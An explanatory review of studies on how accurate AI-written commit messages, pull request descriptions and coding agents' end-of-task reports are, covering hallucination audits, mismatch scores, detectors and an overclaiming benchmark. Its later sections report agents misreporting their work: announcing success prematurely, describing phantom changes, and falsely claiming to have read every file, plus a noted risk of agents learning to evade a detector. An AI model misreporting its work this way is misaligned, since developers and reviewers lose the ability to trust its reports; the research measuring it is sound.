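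Reader satisfaction can't replace a measure of accuracy, because a maintainer who chose a tool by asking users which notes they liked would mostly be choosing for style. Guo and colleagues asked ten Android developers to rate notes for apps whose existing release notes were poor. For accuracy, VerLog averaged 3.63 out of 5 and TextRank, an older method that picks out key sentences, averaged 3.50. For readability, the averages were 4.56 and 2.25. The difference in overall preference was almost as large, with averages of 3.94 and 2.38.

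*Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (Nirujan, 2026) examines a related kind of record. It found missing information in about 47.9% of 80 model-written summaries and fabricated content in 12.3%. These rates may not carry over to changelogs, because a bug report summary condenses a single document, while a changelog condenses many commits and leaves most of them out on purpose.

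To measure the error rate in changelogs, researchers would need a sample of published ones known to be model-written, and would have to check every entry against the diff between the two versions. Finding important changes that the changelog omits would take longer, because someone would have to read the whole diff.

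## Checking generated commit messages by hand

To find out how often generated commit messages are wrong, someone has to read each one next to its diff. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam did this for 804 messages in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (2025) and found hallucinations in 14.2% to 21.6% of them, depending on the model. "Hallucination" usually means model output that contradicts its source or makes claims the source doesn't support.

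Liu and colleagues trained three models on human-written messages from CommitBench, a public collection, then had each model write messages for the same 268 changes, randomly sampled from that collection. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B are general-purpose language models with about 8 and 7 billion parameters, while CCT5 is a much smaller model built for code changes. The training raised the two larger models' BLEU scores from about 9 to 15 out of 100.

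### The decision tree

Two of the study's authors labelled the messages by working through a series of questions:

1. Does the message mean the same as the developer's? If so, it is not a hallucination, and the questions end here.
2. If not, does it clearly depart from the diff, from the task or from its own logic? If the annotators couldn't tell without more facts about the project, they chose "unsure".
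3. If it doesn't depart from any of these, does it say specifically what changed? The label is "informative" if it does and "uninformative" if it doesn't.
4. If it does depart, how? It may misread the diff or add information that the diff lacks ("input inconsistency"), make no sense in itself, merely copy the input, or fail to describe the change at all.

About nine in ten of the hallucinations are input inconsistencies. That label covers both contradictions and additions, so the results don't show how many messages contradict the diff.

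If the annotators had judged messages for the library's timeout commit, they would have labeled "Shorten the payment timeout" an input inconsistency and "Update payments" uninformative. They would probably have labeled a message "unsure" if it gave slow answers at the end of the month as the reason for the change, unless the developer's message gave the same reason. If the commit also deleted the line that logs failed payments, a message that mentioned only the timeout would still count as informative. The guidelines allow a message to be incomplete and to leave out the reason, so the hallucination rate excludes omissions.

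Some messages also pass at the first question without being checked against the diff. Depending on the model, 11.2% to 16.4% of messages passed because they matched the developer's message, whether or not that message was right.

### What the headline rate leaves out

The first five rows of the table give the study's results as percentages of each model's messages. The last three rows show the rate recalculated with the unsure and uninformative messages treated differently.

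| | CCT5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as the developer's message | 11.2 | 12.3 | 16.4 |
| Informative | 48.1 | 42.5 | 44.4 |
| Uninformative | 15.7 | 7.1 | 9.7 |
| Unsure | 5.6 | 16.4 | 15.3 |
| Hallucination | 19.5 | 21.6 | 14.2 |
| Hallucination, as a share of messages not labelled unsure | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.8 |
| Hallucination or unsure | 25.1 | 38.0 | 29.5 |
| Hallucination, unsure or uninformative | 40.8 | 45.1 | 39.2 |

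The headline rate in effect counts every unsure message as sound. If all of them were wrong, the rates would be 25.1% to 38.0%, and CCT5 rather than Qwen would have the lowest. The true rates are presumably somewhere in between. The last row gives the share of messages that either tell a reader too little or may mislead. It is not an error rate, because an uninformative message such as "Minor refactoring in VRaptor" (one of the study's examples) isn't false.

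Nirujan's study of bug report summaries suggests that omissions could add much more. Llama 3.2 summarised 80 reports from Mozilla projects under three headings: the steps that reproduce the fault, what happens, and what should happen. Its instructions were not to invent anything and to write "Not specified" where the report lacked the information. Three annotators labelled the parts of each summary as supported, incomplete or fabricated. The fabricated share was 12.3%, close to Liu and colleagues' hallucination rates, but another 47.9% were incomplete, and the decision tree has no label for those. The summaries were limited to 90 or 180 tokens, which must have caused some of the omissions. A commit message also has less to cover than a bug report summary, so the 47.9% can't simply be added to the rates in the table.

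### Disputed labels

One of the messages that Liu and colleagues print as a hallucination seems to be correct. It concerns Nomad, a program that distributes work across a group of servers. The servers use a protocol called Raft to keep their shared data consistent, and a file named peers.json lists the members of the group, so that they can recover after a failure. In simplified form, the change was:

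```diff
- read peers.json with the old function
+ if the protocol version is below 3:
+     read peers.json with the old function
+ otherwise:
+     read peers.json with a new function
```

CCT5 generated the message "nomad: fix peers.json recovery for protocol version 3" for a commit that adds a branch for version 3 and above. The old function was already there, and the developer also wrote that the commit adds support for "raft 3", so CCT5 named the right version. Liu and colleagues say that the generated message misrepresents the change because they think the commit adds support for versions below 3, but the annotators' label looks wrong.

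Another label is at least debatable. The annotators marked it as a hallucination when Llama described a change as fixing a typo. The diff replaces the variable `$testCase` with `$testCaseClass`, the name that the next line already used. Many programmers would call that a typo, although the correction changes what the program does. Two examples can't show how many of the other labels are wrong, but they show that a hand count of hallucinations can be too high as well as too low.

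The annotators often disagreed at first. They held two pilot rounds of 150 samples each, refining the guidelines as they went. On commit messages, their Cohen's kappa was 0.30 in the first round and 0.38 in the second. They then discussed the remaining disagreements, which raised kappa to 0.96. They split the rest of the samples between them and checked each other's work.

Kappa compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

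```
kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)
```

If the annotators used each label about as often as the table suggests, they would have agreed by chance on roughly 27% of messages. A kappa of 0.38 over all the labels would then mean that they agreed on about 55%. Part of the difficulty is that the guidelines support two labels when a message gives a reason that the diff doesn't show. The reason is an input inconsistency because it is missing from the code change, but the guidelines also say that a reason may need fact-checking, which makes it "unsure".

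These two people reached an agreement of 0.96 by talking through their differences, but another pair might have settled them differently. Anyone who audits commit messages by hand should therefore have two people label every message separately, and publish how closely they agreed before any discussion. Small differences between audits mean little anyway, because with 268 messages per model, sampling error alone is four or five percentage points in either direction.

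Hand checks can be more consistent when the evidence is in one place. Nirujan's annotators, who had everything they needed in the bug report, reached a kappa of 0.85 with three labels. Agreement was much lower on a question of interpretation, with a kappa of 0.20 when three annotators tried to explain why an automatic detector had failed in 30 cases.

### Automatic detectors

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a program could find the hallucinations without a human reader. They computed 26 scores for each message, of five kinds:

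- *Overlap* is the BLEU score against the developer's message.
- *Entailment* is the probability, according to a model trained for this purpose, that the generated message follows from the developer's.
- *Similarity* converts the message and the code into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how close the two lists are.
- *Confidence* is based on how strongly a model favours each word of the message over the alternatives.
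- *Attribution* estimates how much each part of the input contributed to each word of the message.

For attribution, they multiplied each input token by the gradient, which measures how much a small change in that token would change the model's output. They took the largest value for each token of the message and averaged the results:

```
A(i,t) = xᵢ × ∂yₜ/∂xᵢ

score = (1/T) × Σₜ maxᵢ A(i,t)

xᵢ = input token i, yₜ = message token t, T = number of message tokens
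```

They calculated this separately for the changed and unchanged lines, expecting a hallucinated message to draw less on the changed ones. They also measured how much each word depended on the earlier words in the message. Confidence and attribution scores don't require access to the model that wrote the message, because another model can compute them.

Liu and colleagues compared the scores by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound message. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%. The best single score they report for commit messages, a similarity score, reached 61.7%. It worked in the opposite direction from what they expected, since messages that resembled the code more closely were more likely to be hallucinations. Higher confidence from Llama also went with more hallucinations.

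BLEU reached only 35.4% because a high BLEU score is a sign of a sound message. Reversing the score gives 64.6%, slightly better than the reported best. The labels favour BLEU, though, because the annotators automatically passed any message that meant the same as the developer's. BLEU also cannot be used on a new commit, which has no human-written message to compare with.

A weighted combination of scores reached 75.3%, and leaving out the two scores that need the developer's message made almost no difference. The combination would still rank a hallucination and a sound message in the wrong order about one time in four. Liu and colleagues don't describe testing it on messages they hadn't used to fit the weights, so the result may be too optimistic. The combinations classified 76% to 79% of the messages correctly, which is about what a program would get by calling every message sound.

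Later detectors mostly have a language model compare the text with the code, as in *HalluJudge* (2026), which checks code review comments. Missing information may be hard to find even with a trained detector. Nirujan trained models on summaries with deliberate errors, and the best one recognised 95% of the additions but only 38% of the removals.

### Checks on newer models

The rates of 14.2% to 21.6% don't describe current systems. The three models have at most about 8 billion parameters, and they saw only a diff, which the training setup cut off at 512 or 1,024 tokens. Liu and colleagues left out commercial models because of the cost. The same three models hallucinated in 42.8% to 47.0% of the code review comments they wrote, so the rate also depends heavily on the task.

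The most relevant recent check is *LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information* (Ren, Shi and colleagues, 2026), in which two evaluators rated messages for 50 commits without knowing who or what had written them. The messages came from the commits' developers and from GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each run with two reasoning settings and four kinds of input. On correctness, a 5 means that the diff or the linked issue supports every statement, a 3 allows minor errors or unsupported information, and a 2 means major factual errors. The models' average scores ranged from 4.32 to 4.72, compared with 4.01 for the developers.

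An average like this can't be converted into an error rate, because it would be 4.6 if 80% of the messages scored 5 and the rest scored 3, or if 60% scored 5 and the rest scored 4. Ren and colleagues don't report how often the two evaluators agreed. The developers' messages may also have lost marks for true statements that neither the diff nor the issue supports.

The study shows that a change can improve the overlap scores while making messages less correct. When Ren and colleagues added a similar past commit to the prompt, together with its message and issue, BLEU rose by 29.5% on average, but the correctness rating fell in all four model settings, for instance from 4.70 to 4.43 for DeepSeek with reasoning. They suggest the models may have copied unrelated details from the example.

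Other recent evaluations don't provide a hand-checked rate. In *CAMGen*, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave three evaluators searchable copies of each project from before and after the change, which is more evidence than a diff provides. But the evaluators rated how complete, well explained, concise and readable the messages were, with no separate score for whether they were true. Wan and colleagues' figures for invented changes come from a model judge.

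The closest thing to a hand-checked error rate for a newer model covers Claude's replies during the work, including explanations and design proposals, not commit messages. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined the development of a single program written entirely by AI and found at least one inaccuracy in roughly one in four or five of these replies. When Claude was reporting or verifying a fact, it was accurate 94.3% of the time.

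The error rate per message can be much higher than the error rate per statement. If 2% of statements are wrong, and errors occur independently, a message with one statement has a 2% chance of containing an error, while a message with ten has an 18% chance. Liu and colleagues found about the same average rate for their much weaker models. An agent that explains each change at length could therefore get far more of its statements right than those models did and still write as many messages containing an error.

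## Pull request descriptions by coding agents in public repositories

The false commit messages counted by hand came from models that researchers ran for their studies. To study what agents write in real projects, researchers mostly use AIDev, a public collection of 932,791 GitHub pull requests opened by five coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code). They usually sample the 33,596 pull requests to projects with more than 100 stars, which are GitHub's bookmarks and a rough sign of popularity. Codex wrote 21,799 of these and Claude Code only 459, so results for "agents" mostly reflect Codex. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and the models behind the agents have changed since.

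### A score for mismatched descriptions

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, searched 23,247 of these pull requests for descriptions that don't fit the code. They gave each description a score from 0 to 1:

```
score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type
```

- *Scope*: does the length of the description suit the amount of changed code?
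- *File types*: if the description mentions tests or documentation, did such files change?
- *Task type*: does the wording suit the kind of task, such as a bug fix?

Two authors also read 600 of the pull requests and labelled each description as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, agreeing with a kappa of 0.892. They set the cutoff at 0.61, where the score best reproduced their labels, and counted every description below it as a clear mismatch. That gave 406 mismatches, or 1.7% of the full set. The rate was 0.4% for Devin, 0.8% for Codex, 0.9% for Claude Code, 4.5% for Cursor and 8.7% for Copilot. Claude Code's rate comes from two mismatches among 220 pull requests.

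The 1.7% is probably too low. Among the 600 labeled descriptions, the score flagged 54.8% of the misaligned ones, and 74.2% of its flags were right. Those percentages imply small counts, with 23 of 42 misaligned descriptions flagged and 8 false alarms. If the score did equally well on all 23,247 pull requests, about 550 descriptions would be misaligned, or 2.4%. But the 600 weren't a random sample, because the annotators drew from every range of scores. Of the 569 descriptions the score didn't flag, 19 (3.3%) were misaligned. If the same share held for all unflagged descriptions, the overall rate would be 4.6%. The evidence fits a rate of 2% to 5% better than 1.7%. Even that range leaves out descriptions that are only partly wrong, since Gong and colleagues counted "partially aligned" as aligned.

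The score is also a poor measure of whether individual statements are true. Suppose the agent that raised the library's payment timeout had written "Lower the payment timeout to 5 seconds". This false description would score about the same as a true one, because its length suits a one-line change, it mentions no tests, and its wording fits the same kind of task. A description that gave an invented reason for the change would also score about the same.

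### What the mismatches consist of

To sort the mismatches into types, Gong and colleagues labelled another 374 pull requests that the score had flagged, bringing the total to 974. They found 432 that were partially or fully misaligned. GPT-5.2 drafted eight categories, which two annotators refined and used to sort the mismatches.

The largest category, at 45.4%, was "phantom changes", where the description includes changes that the code doesn't contain. Another 22.0% understated the scope of the change by leaving out something significant, and 18.8% consisted of placeholder or generic text, which often has too little content to be false.

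These are shares of the mismatches the annotators examined, and the sampling favours mismatches that the score can detect. Copilot also strongly affects the result, because it wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests and 74.0% of its mismatches were phantom changes. Cursor's most common mismatch was understated scope, at 52.8%.

Some phantom changes may be plans that the agent described before starting work and never carried out. Gong and colleagues advise users to check that the agent committed anything, and reviewers to look for an empty diff or phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". The category covers both empty diffs, which a reviewer can spot at once, and false sentences about real changes, which are much harder to notice.

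Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Gong and colleagues call this "51.7% lower", but the difference is 51.7 percentage points, which makes the acceptance rate about 65% lower in relative terms. The rates were 3.4% and 59.4% for Copilot, and 62.5% and 87.2% for Codex. The difference wasn't statistically significant for the other three agents. Mismatches were still associated with lower acceptance in a regression that controlled for the agent, the kind of task and the size of the change. This doesn't show that the descriptions caused the rejections, because maintainers would also reject unfinished work that was described honestly.

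The delay in merging is less certain. Flagged pull requests took 55.8 hours on average to merge, compared with 16.0 for the rest, but maintainers merged only 115 flagged ones. The breakdown by agent covers 112 of these and averages about 34 hours, so three very slow pull requests seem to account for much of the 55.8-hour average. The delay is statistically significant only for Codex, at 38.6 hours compared with 5.7. Copilot's eight flagged pull requests merged faster than its others, at 24.0 hours compared with 70.2, but with so few cases this could be chance.

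### Comparing agents with people

Gong and colleagues examined only agents' descriptions, so their rates can't show whether agents are worse than people. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared 647 agent pull requests with 571 human ones using similarity scores, which measure how close two texts are in meaning.

Pham and Ghaleb measured how similar real commit messages were to messages that CodeT5, an older model, wrote from the same diffs. The median similarity was 0.72 for agents and 0.68 for people. They also compared pull request descriptions with the messages of the commits inside them, and here people scored slightly higher, at 0.88 against 0.86. They conclude that agents describe individual changes precisely but struggle to summarise a whole pull request.

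The evidence that agents summarise poorly is weak. The gap is tiny, and descriptions are compared with commit messages, not with the diff, so an agent that copied a false commit message into the description would score well. A description that added the reason for the change could score lower, because the commit messages might not mention it. In the full dataset, the median agent pull request has only one commit, so there is often little to summarise.

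*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared the descriptions of merged pull requests, 24,014 by agents and 5,081 by humans, with their diffs. The agent descriptions scored slightly higher on every measure, for example averaging 0.936 against 0.929 with a model called CodeBERT. But Ogenrwot and Businge first removed the plus and minus signs from the diffs. Without the signs, a change that raises a timeout contains the same words as one that lowers it. The scale is also hard to interpret, because even the worst match among the agent descriptions scored 0.72.

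Gong and colleagues used a different model to test whether similarity can find mismatches. This method flagged 60% of all pull requests, and only 8.3% of its flags on the labelled sample were correct. A high similarity score shows that a description is about roughly the same thing as the code. A difference of a few hundredths between agents and people is no evidence of which makes more false claims.

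Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, conclude that a model's verdicts on pull requests partly reflect how the pull requests are presented. They compared 1,454 pairs of agent and human pull requests from the same projects, looking for evidence of testing that suits the change. A model judged three kinds of evidence, and a fixed rule judged the fourth from the changed files and the project's file list. Agent pull requests scored higher on all four. Adjusting for linked issues, included tests and size shrank the gaps by 34% to 60%, and the remaining difference on the rule-based measure could have been zero. The tool agreed with human labels in only 4% to 60% of cases, depending on the measure, although the human raters often disagreed with each other too.

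### Message quality and acceptance

Two studies graded agents' commit messages with C-Good, a classifier that Tian and colleagues trained to classify messages by whether they state what changed and why. Its only input is the message, so an invented reason can still meet that criterion.

In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) applied it to all the commits in the AIDev sample. The table shows their results beside Gong and colleagues' mismatch rates. The last column gives the median time until someone merged or closed a pull request, from *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026).

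| Agent | Clear mismatches | Commit messages graded good | Pull requests accepted | Hours until merged or closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.9% | 68% | 66% | 1.95 |
| Cursor | 4.5% | 63% | 67% | 0.90 |
| Devin | 0.4% | 57% | 55% | 8.91 |
| Copilot | 8.7% | 41% | 45% | 13.0 |
| Codex | 0.8% | 32% | 83% | 0.02 |

Codex has by far the highest acceptance rate despite having the lowest share of good messages, while Devin has the second-lowest acceptance rate and the fewest mismatches. Half of Codex's pull requests were resolved within about a minute, which is hardly enough time to compare the description carefully with the diff.

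*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) applied the same classifier to 2,823 commit messages from 675 pull requests about security. Maintainers had accepted the pull requests containing 45.6% of the good messages and 58.0% of the poor ones. Most of the gap comes from two agents. Codex wrote mostly poor messages and had very high acceptance, while Devin wrote mostly good ones and had low acceptance. Without them, the figures are 47.9% and 49.8%, so the gap doesn't mean that reviewers prefer poor messages. The counts are per message, so a pull request with twenty commits counts twenty times.

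Acceptance of a pull request is good evidence that its description is accurate only if someone independent checked the description before deciding, and often there is no written record of such a check. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 61.4% of the agent pull requests in the AIDev sample received no review. Of those that were reviewed, 58.8% were reviewed only by AI, so about 16% of all the agent pull requests had a review that involved a person.

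In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of those by agents and 31% of those by people. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with fewer than 2% of the human comments on people's pull requests.

Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that the same account submitted and merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of human ones. A developer who directed the agent may have read the work closely before submitting it, even if there is no recorded review. But that developer already knows what the change is for and doesn't need the description. In the paper's statistical model of acceptance, facts about the submitter accounted for 76% of the explanatory power, and features of the description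 for less than 1%.

The choice of projects can reverse a comparison of agent and human merge rates. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers changes to files that set up servers and networks. Agent pull requests that didn't disclose the agent had a merge rate of 87.4%, 8.5 percentage points above the human rate. When compared with human pull requests in the same projects, their merge rate was 4.0 points lower.

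Acceptance is also a poor indicator of code quality. In Rabbi and colleagues' sample, an automatic scanner found new security weaknesses in 14% of accepted pull requests and 13% of rejected ones. Maintainers gave no reason for 38.8% of their rejections, so even a rejection is rarely evidence that someone caught a false description.

Reviewers describe a stricter practice. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. These answers are self-reported and may not match what reviewers actually do. The survey is also more recent than the AIDev data, so habits may have changed.

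### Long messages that leave out the point

Length is the clearest difference between agents' commit messages and people's. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect unsigned agent commits, found a median of 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people in the same repositories. Claude Code's commits were also larger, with a median of 60 changed lines against 21, but this roughly threefold difference is smaller than the sevenfold difference in message length. Copilot's median across all its commits was 14 words, so not every agent writes long messages. People's messages have also grown slightly, from a median of 7 words in 2020–21 to 9 in 2025–26.

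In July 2026 Kenton Varda, an engineer at Cloudflare, banned AI-written change descriptions on his team, including commit messages, pull request descriptions and tickets. He called them "worse than useless" for review because they spelled out details he could easily see in the code but left out the higher-level framing he needed to understand what the code was broadly doing.

A count of false claims would miss this omission. Gong and colleagues' score would probably miss it too, because its scope component compares the description's length with the amount of code, and these descriptions are long.

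Other developers complain mainly about the length. In *Commit sigining and message policy*, posted to a mailing list of the free software project KDE, Akseli (2026) asked contributors to write their own descriptions because the tools' long texts make people skim. *I want your own words* (2026) made the same request but conceded that a model might make it easier for someone to report a bug.

Some developers are happy to let agents write their commit messages and pull request descriptions. In *You're Not a Better Engineer Because You Type Git Commands by Hand* (2026), a programmer with 27 years' experience wrote that agents now handle both more consistently than most teams ever did. Instructions can help too. *Why I still hand write my commit messages* (2026) describes having Claude Fable study 100 of the author's commits and turn them into guidance for writing new ones. Claude's messages improved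 but still didn't quite match the author's style.

These are individual opinions, but they don't all conflict, because the descriptions serve different needs. *generating ai descriptions of automated pull requests* (2026) describes a project in which a program regenerates code from Slack's published definitions. The program used to label each pull request "Update API" with the date, which gave reviewers no information about what had changed. Now Copilot describes the diff. The reason for these changes is always the same, so reviewers only need to know what changed, and the diff contains that information. Varda could already see what had changed and wanted to know the purpose of the change, which a model can often explain only if someone has told it.

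## Coding agents' reports on their own work

Commit messages and pull request descriptions mostly describe changed lines, which Git can reproduce years later. An agent's report at the end of a task covers more. If an agent writes "I raised the timeout and ran the test suite. All 212 tests passed," the diff shows the new timeout but not whether the tests ran or passed. Agents also report that they read certain files, that a fix solved the problem, or that the new version is running on the server.

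To check the sentence about the tests, a reader needs the session log, which holds the messages, commands and outputs of one working session. The log has to show that the agent ran the tests after changing the timeout and that the output listed no failures. Even a complete log can leave a claim unresolved, because it doesn't preserve the machine the agent worked on, so nobody can repeat the test under the same conditions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 395 disputed claims and could not resolve 56 of them because the logs didn't establish what state the work was in.

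### What developers complain about

Researchers can study work reports because some developers publish their session logs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected logs from public GitHub projects whose developers had installed Entire, a tool that records each session and links it to the resulting commits. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects, with about 69% of the data from Claude Code. These developers are early adopters who work in public, and sessions they abandoned before making a commit may be missing. The developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts.

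In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined 5,785 of these sessions with 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, for a total of 20,574. They used GPT-5.4 to look for misalignment episodes, meaning points where a developer's objection or correction showed that the agent had gone wrong. A second pass discarded 46% of the candidates, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

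In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by announcing success too early. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misunderstanding what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. The 22.58% is a share of developers' complaints, not of agents' reports, and it leaves out false statements that developers didn't notice or dealt with without complaining. About 3,600 episodes involved misreporting, so at most 18% of the sessions contained one, and fewer if some sessions contained several.

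Tang and colleagues found that this share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall number of episodes per user message fell. Misreporting may therefore not have become more frequent; other problems may have declined faster. The growth is also uncertain, because it was statistically significant in the combined data but not for code editor agents or terminal agents separately. Misreporting makes up more of the complaints about terminal agents (26.66% against 20.36%), and the terminal sessions come mostly from the later months, so a change in tools could explain part of the rise.

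### What the reports get wrong

Yang and colleagues started from the SWE-chat episodes that Tang and colleagues had classified as misreporting. They kept the cases in which a developer challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the error. They compared each claim with the log and sorted the 339 they could resolve into four kinds. The shares add up to more than 100% because a claim can belong to more than one kind.

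| Kind of error | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending the finished work to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent presented one possible cause of missing sound as the established cause |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | The agent said a fix was in a pull request that had merged over an hour before the fix existed |

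In one case of overstated success, a developer reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine meant to create the tables and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the routine only after that, and found that it had created no tables. The routine discarded every chunk of SQL, the language of database commands, because each one began with a comment.

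The agent had added the calls, so a commit message that said only "Call table setup at startup" would have been faithful. The false claim was about the effect of the change. A reader could have caught it only by following the calls into the routine or running the program.

Many of the disputed reports cited real evidence that showed less than the agent claimed. One agent tested a plugin's startup using a stand-in for the service the plugin normally connects to, then told the developer that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung at the next attempt. The agent that sent its work to the wrong repository had first passed 225 tests, but no test of the code could have caught that mistake.

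The 69.3% may not hold for errors that nobody noticed. Developers discover a failed fix just by trying the program, but they can easily miss a miscounted list or a wrong explanation.

Sorting out a disputed claim took an average of 4.29 further user messages (median three), and about one case in ten took nine or more. The agent's recorded working time averaged 12.71 minutes (median 5.57). The false claim accounts for only part of these figures, because they include repairing the work itself, such as sending it to the right repository, which the developer would also have needed after an honest report.

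### How often a report contains an unfaithful claim

Yang and colleagues drew 500 other SWE-chat sessions at random to get a rate that doesn't depend on complaints. They took one report from each session where they could, and 435 of these qualified as work reports. One author checked each report's claims against the conversation and tool outputs before it, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%): 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

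Yang and colleagues count both false and unsupported claims as "unfaithful" and don't give separate rates for the two. An agent failed only if its claim conflicted with the log or identifiably went beyond it. Skipping a test wasn't enough by itself, and claims that the researchers couldn't resolve didn't count against the agent. Sampling error alone is about ±4.5 percentage points. The researchers also don't report how often two people working independently agreed on these labels. Such agreement was low at first for commit messages, which are easier to check.

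They also built FaithDetector, a program that does this checking automatically. It gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the report and the log up to that point. The model lists the checkable claims, compares each with the log using the four kinds of error as a guide, and returns a verdict with its evidence. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material with a plain prompt: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

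Yang and colleagues scored both methods by macro-F1. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged claims that really were unfaithful, with recall, the share of unfaithful claims that the method flagged:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the same score for faithful claims. FaithDetector scored 93.06% and the plain prompt 80.42%. The published percentages imply that about 484 of the 2,356 test claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed about 63 of these and wrongly flagged about 42 faithful claims, while the plain prompt missed about 195 and wrongly flagged about 78.

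In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down. The code used a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector caught the discrepancy, but the plain prompt didn't. However, FaithDetector can be too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. The annotators had accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file.

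The list of error types probably doesn't account for all of the 13-point gap. The plain prompt didn't ask for a verdict on every claim, and the scoring counted any claim without a verdict as faithful, so a prompt that asked for a claim-by-claim check might have closed some of the gap. The test also left out claims that annotators couldn't resolve, which a developer would still have to deal with. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector, and they warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

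### Claims to have read every file

Whether an agent opened a file is one of the few things a log can settle without much interpretation. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built a test called OverclaimBench around that question. It has five tasks:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of the configuration of a company's servers and networks (100 files)
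- a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
- a check of a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a work plan for a software team, drawn from its list of open tasks (519 files)

Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each set of files. They ran eight commercial models in their makers' own coding tools and four models with downloadable weights in Claude Code, with each model attempting each task 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. The prompts asked the agents to say how they had scoped their review and did not pressure them to hide anything.

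A program then searched the tool outputs in each log for lines that occur in only one of the files, and counted a file as touched if at least one of those lines appeared. When an agent had left files untouched, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's report with the list of those files and judged whether the agent had admitted the gap, not mentioned it, or falsely claimed full coverage. Smyth and colleagues call the last two misleading.

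| Model | Runs | All files touched | Gap admitted | Silent | False claim | Misleading, as a share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |
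| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100 | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
| All | 1,140 | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80.4% |

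Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of the runs, and their reports were misleading in 80.4% of those runs, or 54.6% of all runs. A review can be sound without covering every file, since a targeted search is sometimes better, but the reader needs to know which files the agent skipped.

In the most extreme published example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully said that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had never opened 85 of them. In one run, Opus 5 honestly reported how many proofs it had read line by line and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you."

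The test for touching a file is lenient. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent covered less than half of the lines. An agent that then claimed to have read everything in full still passed.

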